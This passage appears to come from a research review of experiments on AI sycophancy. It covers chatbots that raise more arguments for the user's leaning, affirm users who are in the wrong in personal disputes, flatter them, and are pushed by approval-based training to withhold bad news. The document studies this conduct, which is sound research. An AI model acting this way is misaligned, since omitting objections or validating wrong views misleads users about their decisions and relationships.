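Participants read about a decision and said which way they were leaning. For each decision, they were then randomly assigned to go straight to their final choice, talk to an ordinary chatbot for a few minutes first, or do the same with a chatbot that had an extra instruction to help them "feel confident in the way they're leaning". Both chatbots ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, and the suggested opening message stated which way the user leaned.

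The researchers listed 201 arguments for and against the various choices and had another language model check which ones came up. They report that the ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's leaning. That figure adds two gaps of about 14 points, one for the arguments on each side of a decision. According to their regression coefficients, the chatbot raised about 40 percent of the arguments on the user's side and 26 percent of those on the other.

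To measure the effect on choices, they compared people who had leaned in opposite directions. Without a chat, the two groups' final choices were 1.03 standard deviations apart on average. If the chatbot had acted as an echo chamber, chatting with it would have widened this gap.

| | No chat | Ordinary chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments for the user's leaning that came up | – | 40% | 45% |
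| Arguments against it that came up | – | 26% | 16% |
| Gap as reported, in points | – | 29 | 59 |
| Supporting share of the arguments raised | – | 62% | 77% |
| Distance between the two groups' choices | 1.03 | 0.81 | 1.00 |

The ordinary chatbot instead drew the groups together by 0.22 standard deviations, about a fifth of the distance between them. The estimated effect was in this direction in 25 of the 30 tasks. The only task where the chatbot pushed the groups apart by an at least marginally significant amount asked people what they would pay for two bags of coffee.

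Choices that move together aren't necessarily better. In the seven tasks with a correct answer, though, the ordinary chatbot reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations. The other tasks had no correct answer, so the only sign of improvement was that people felt surer of their choices.

The extra instruction worked mainly by removing objections. It cut the share of opposing arguments that came up by about ten percentage points and raised the share of supporting ones by about five. The groups then ended up almost as far apart as without a chat, and the small difference from having no chat could be chance. So sycophancy pushed people toward their initial leanings, but even this stronger sycophancy only cancelled the benefit of the advice and did not polarise choices on average.

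### Why lopsided advice can still inform

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people have usually thought of the arguments for their own side already, so the opposing ones influence them more. Suppose, for example, that there are ten arguments for a business plan and ten against, and the person who wrote it has thought of eight in favour and two against. At the rates in the table, the ordinary chatbot mentions four arguments in favour, of which 0.8 are new to the writer on average, and 2.6 against, of which 2.1 are new. Most of the new arguments are therefore against the plan, even though the chatbot mentions more in favour.

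With the more sycophantic chatbot, the author would hear 0.9 new arguments in favour and 1.2 against, a nearly even split. An author who started with seven arguments in favour and three against would learn slightly more arguments in favour than against. The same chatbot could therefore correct the views of people who start out one-sided and mislead people who start with a fairer view.

The results also fit two other explanations. A little flattery may make people more willing to listen to an objection, and people may discount praise because they expect it. The data count against two others. If people had rebelled against flattery, more of it should have drawn their choices closer together, but the choices moved further apart. If the chat had only added noise to people's decisions, those decisions would not have become more accurate.

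The experiment had no impartial chatbot condition, so it does not directly measure how much the lean reduced convergence between the groups. The two chat conditions allow a rough guess. When the reported gap rose from 29 to 59 points, the groups converged by 0.18 standard deviations less. If the relationship is linear, a chatbot with no gap would have drawn the groups together by about 0.39 standard deviations, and the ordinary lean removed a little under half of that.

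The experiment also had no developer with verdicts to pass on. The chatbots' useful content came from their own training, a source that the economists' pure intermediaries lack. The experiment is good evidence that a sycophantic model can give people useful information, but much weaker evidence of how well such a model would relay a warning that its developer wanted users to get.

Batista and Griffiths' rule-discovery experiment, in which people grew surer of wrong rules, can be reconciled with Conlon and Schwardmann's findings. Biased advice can be worse than unbiased evidence, which Batista and Griffiths' comparison group saw, but still better than no help, which is what Conlon and Schwardmann's comparison group had.

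### What researchers expected, and how other models compare

Conlon and Schwardmann described the 30 tasks to 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, and asked them to predict the results. About 85 percent correctly expected the chatbot to be sycophantic. But 82 percent also expected it to make people's choices diverge, a share that varied little by seniority or field. Only six researchers predicted both that the chatbot would make choices converge and that sycophancy would work against this. Most of the others who expected convergence thought that sycophancy would backfire.

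To check whether the experiment had used unusually restrained models, the researchers sent the same opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. Every one raised more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. About 65 percent were less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment, and all were less sycophantic than the version with the extra instruction. Sycophancy showed no clear trend among models released since 2024. The comparison was made in May 2026 and covered only first replies, so it can't show whether newer models are more sycophantic or whether models become more so in longer conversations.

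It also covers only one kind of sycophancy, and rankings of models depend heavily on which kind is tested. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) compares two published tests. Google's Gemini ranks as the most sycophantic model in the test of whether models abandon a correct answer when the user objects, but as the least sycophantic in the test of how far they validate people who ask for personal advice. In a survey by the same researchers, 94 percent of 106 experts agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, but they disagreed about which behaviours count.

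### Advice about personal conflicts

Few of the 30 tasks involved anyone's pride. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (*Science*, March 2026), Cheng and colleagues studied quarrels, where being wrong is more painful. They first compared 11 models with people. Human advisers affirmed 39 percent of the actions that users described in general requests for advice. According to The Decoder, the models' rates were 38 to 55 percentage points higher. The paper's headline figure, that AI affirms users 49 percent more often than humans do, is therefore best read as 49 percentage points, which means the models affirmed users about twice as often. In disputes where members of a Reddit forum had judged the user to be in the wrong, the models also sided with the user 51 percent of the time.

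Three experiments with 2,405 people tested the effects of such affirmation. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the forum, again as the person its members had blamed. They read a reply that either affirmed what they had done or sided with the forum. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own past with an affirming or a critical chatbot for eight turns. The table shows the difference affirmation made, in points on a seven-point scale.

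| | Imagined dispute, first experiment | Imagined dispute, second experiment | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being in the right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

When participants wrote to the other person, 75 percent of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had received affirmation. The effects were smaller for real conflicts, perhaps because people remember much more about their own quarrels than a short description includes. Nobody had judged who was to blame in the real conflicts, so participants who became more convinced they were right were not necessarily mistaken.

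These results contradict Conlon and Schwardmann's less directly than they seem to, because Cheng and colleagues compared affirming replies with critical ones, not with neutral replies or no advice. They had tried neutral replies, but readers often took them as affirming. The differences in the table therefore combine any increase from affirmation with any decrease from criticism, and criticism may account for much of the total.

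Other evidence fits that reading. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one in a study of 1,099 people. A single conversation with the sycophantic chatbot did not make people blame the other party more, or make them less willing to see that party's side. If so, the main harm from an affirming model in a quarrel is that it fails to warn users who are in the wrong and would have listened.

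The shift in beliefs is also weaker evidence of naivety than it seems. Suppose half of the people who ask about a quarrel are in the wrong, and a chatbot affirms everyone who is in the right and 51 percent of those who aren't. A user who knows these rates should raise their belief that they are right from 0.5 to 0.66 after affirmation, and lower it to 0 after criticism. So even if users fully accounted for the bias, those who were affirmed would be much more confident that they were right than those who were criticized.

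### Flattering tone and lost content

LaMontagne's *AI Sycophancy* describes how researchers at the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy distinguish two kinds of sycophancy. Numerical sycophancy moves the content of an answer away from the facts and toward what the user believes. Verbal sycophancy is flattery, reassurance and a pleasing tone. A chatbot can be verbally sycophantic without being numerically so, for example by calling a plan wonderful and then listing everything wrong with it.

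Suppose the evidence gives a user's business plan a 30 percent chance of success, and the user hopes for 60 percent. The reply "This is a thoughtful plan, and about three in ten like it succeed" is verbal sycophancy at most. The reply "roughly 45 percent", with no praise, is numerical sycophancy. Only the second reply distorts the information, although a user could misread the first by taking its warmth as a judgment of the plan's chances.

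Leaving out objections fits neither label perfectly, since every statement may be true and the tone may be cool. Here it counts as the numerical kind because the user loses content. Researchers have studied this subtler form less. Of the 70 papers that Ye and colleagues reviewed, 44 examined models that openly gave in to a user's error on a verifiable point, and only 16 examined framing or omission that favoured a user's opinion.

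Several experiments suggest that the content of a chatbot's reply affects people's judgments, while its tone mostly affects how they feel about the conversation. In Conlon and Schwardmann's data, the share of supporting arguments best predicted the effect on choices, followed by the chatbot's agreement and then its flattery. Cheng and colleagues gave some participants a warm, human-sounding reply and others a flat, machine-like one with the same verdict. The style did not significantly affect how right participants felt they were or how willing they were to make amends.

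In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje and colleagues report three experiments with 3,285 people on four political topics. They varied whether the AI presented facts one-sidedly and whether it validated the user. The one-sided presentation made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while validation made the conversation more enjoyable.

*The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split in spoken conversations about feminism with 616 people in Britain. A chatbot instructed to hold a position moved opinions toward that position, even while it flattered people who disagreed. Its flattery was not associated with how far opinions moved, but it affected how people experienced the conversation. Nearly all the conversations contained flattery, though, so there was little variation from which to detect an effect.

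If this division holds, a developer has more room than the theory allowed, because the model could earn approval with its tone without changing its verdict. But some verdicts hurt however kindly the model puts them. In Cheng and colleagues' imagined disputes, people rated the affirming reply higher than the critical one, and a warmer style raised neither rating. The MIT group is running an experiment that varies both kinds of sycophancy and measures the quality of people's decisions, which should help settle how far tone can substitute for agreement.

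### Whether users notice

Users can allow for a bias only if they notice it, and most participants in *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) did not. In the study, 24 students with some knowledge of machine learning tried to repair two faulty models, using a different chatbot for each. One chatbot confirmed the students' misconceptions and the other corrected them. Students achieved on average 49 percent of the possible improvement with the correcting chatbot. With the confirming one they achieved 5 percent, which was indistinguishable from no improvement.

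In interviews afterwards, 12 of the 24 students said they had noticed no difference between the chatbots, and another five mentioned only differences such as formatting or depth of explanation. Some students blamed themselves for the poor results. One thought the confirming chatbot had offered no alternatives because their questions had not been open enough. The confirming chatbot reduced the accuracy of frequent chatbot users' beliefs less than other students', but frequent users were no better at spotting it. They may have had habits that protected them even when they did not notice that the chatbot was confirming their views.

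People seem to have trouble recognising agreement as bias. Participants in Rathje and colleagues' experiments saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. Cheng and colleagues' participants often described the affirming chatbot as "objective" or "fair". Those who saw it as more objective also shifted further toward believing they were in the right.

Some users notice sycophancy. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) analysed 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a ChatGPT forum on Reddit. One frequent clue was gushing praise at the start of an answer. Praise reveals only verbal sycophancy, so users who relied on this clue would miss a chatbot that stopped giving compliments but still omitted objections. Other users ran better tests by proposing ideas they knew to be bad,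 putting the same question to another company's model, or pretending to be somebody else. People who post about sycophancy are hardly typical users, so we can't infer from the study how common such checks are.

Users can probably get less biased feedback by presenting their work as somebody else's. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, by Naveed and Fain, includes a test of how an ordinary GPT-5.4-mini responds to arguments, poems and mathematical work. Excluding ties, its feedback became more positive in 80 percent of comparisons when the user claimed to have written the work, 95 percent when the user claimed to like it, and 2 percent when the user claimed to dislike it. The model shifted toward negative opinions as readily as positive ones, so authors who express doubts about their work are no better protected from biased feedback than those who express pride in it.

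Conlon and Schwardmann's results suggest that users are partly naive. After the ordinary chat, people's choices moved away from their initial leanings on average, whereas wholly naive users who took the balance of arguments at face value should have moved further toward them. But people became surer of their choices after the more sycophantic chat than after the ordinary one, even though its advice reduced their errors by less. An informed user who could tell the two chatbots apart would have gained less certainty from the worse adviser.

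Participants who listed sycophancy as a drawback of AI responded to the ordinary chatbot much as the others did. This fits the earlier finding that warning labels lowered trust in a chatbot without reliably reducing its influence. But people who used AI at least weekly benefited more than infrequent users, in that their choices moved together more.

### Whether users want more flattery

Cheng and colleagues found that people rated the affirming model's replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality, trusted the model somewhat more, and were 13 percent more willing to return to it for similar questions. The researchers conclude that developers have little incentive to reduce sycophancy, because the behaviour that causes harm also attracts users.

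Conlon and Schwardmann found the opposite preference. After each chat, participants rated how useful and enjoyable it was and said whether they wanted the same chatbot again in a later task. For a small random share of them, the answer determined which chatbot they got, so participants had a reason to answer honestly. On a five-point scale, the extra sycophancy lowered usefulness ratings by 0.07 points and enjoyment ratings by 0.03. It also lowered the share who wanted the same chatbot again by 1.5 percentage points, from about 65 percent. These effects are tiny, and the last one is only marginally significant, but nothing suggests that people wanted more flattery.

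Most of the disagreement disappears when each study's chatbots are compared with ordinary ones. In their live chats, Cheng and colleagues compared a chatbot that endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models do with one that was much more critical than anything people normally meet. Conlon and Schwardmann started from roughly the commercial level and made the chatbot more affirming. Together, the two papers suggest that users' approval rises from a critical chatbot to an ordinary one and then stops rising.

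Naveed and Fain had 200 people each discuss policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of four versions of the same model. One version put accuracy first, one had no special instructions, and two were sycophantic to different degrees. On a five-point scale, the accuracy-first version scored 0.78 points lower than the ordinary one for respect, 0.64 lower for satisfaction and 0.52 lower for trust. The sycophantic versions did not score significantly better than the ordinary one on any of these measures, but with about 50 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small difference.

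| Experiment | Subject of the advice | Chatbots compared | What users preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Personal conflicts | Critical, affirming | Affirming |
| Rathje and colleagues | Politics | Disagreeable, sycophantic | Sycophantic |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Personal situations | Challenging, neutral, sycophantic | Sycophantic (54.6 percent chose it) |
| Naveed and Fain | Policy questions | Accurate, ordinary, two sycophantic | Any but the accurate one |
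| Bo and colleagues | Repairing models | Correcting, confirming | No difference in rated helpfulness |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Thirty economic decisions | Ordinary, more sycophantic | Ordinary, slightly |

The subject of the conversation probably matters too. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people talk briefly to three unlabelled chatbots about a personal situation and then choose one to continue with. Those who picked the sycophantic one mostly said it understood them best or was the easiest to talk to, and they were no more likely than the others to say their choice gave the most useful advice. The neutral chatbot was less warm than an ordinary model, because a second step removed any validating language left by the first. People in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, by contrast, seem to have wanted help with the task more than company. They asked for a chat more often when the task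 was complex or had a correct answer, and less often when it raised a moral question.

A company may therefore win few users with extra flattery, but could lose some with a noticeably blunter model. Competition might then keep sycophancy roughly where it is, which would fit the lack of a trend among the 54 models. But the accurate chatbot in Naveed and Fain's experiment may have lost points for its manner rather than its judgment. Their instructions changed both, so a model that disagreed more gracefully might have lost fewer.

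### What the ratings say about the approval function

The harm from an approval-seeking model depends on the shape of v(q), and none of these experiments plots approval against belief. They do rule out some simple shapes. Conlon and Schwardmann's more sycophantic chatbot left people surer of their own choice but scored slightly lower on approval, so approval cannot have been an increasing function of confidence alone. In those tasks it must have depended partly on whether the conversation seemed useful.

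In personal conflicts, belief in being right and approval rose together, as a rising v(q) predicts. Training a model on ratings from such conversations would push it to withhold bad news more than training it on ratings from tax questions would. A developer who estimated the approval function from a mixture of the two could badly underestimate this pressure in personal conflicts.

Approval could level off above the ordinary amount of sycophancy for either of two reasons. It may be a threshold or concave function of the user's belief, in which case suppressing bad news would raise a model's approval the most. Or it may be linear in belief and users may be informed, so that more flattery leaves their average belief unchanged. To tell these apart, an experimenter would have to record each user's belief and rating after the same answer, and compare the ratings of users whose beliefs differ.

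Users' ratings may not closely reflect their real results. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants rated GPT-5.2 as 0.18 points more useful than the older GPT-4o, so people do reward what looks like better help. But Bo and colleagues' students gave two chatbots similar ratings for helpfulness and reliability, although one had helped them achieve nearly half of the possible improvement and the other almost none. Training a model on ratings like these would do little to favor correcting a misconception over confirming it. The students did rate their own improvement as greater with the correcting chatbot, though with only 24 people the difference was barely significant. A developer who asked users whether their work had improved, instead of whether the answer was helpful, might get a reward more closely tied to the user's decision.
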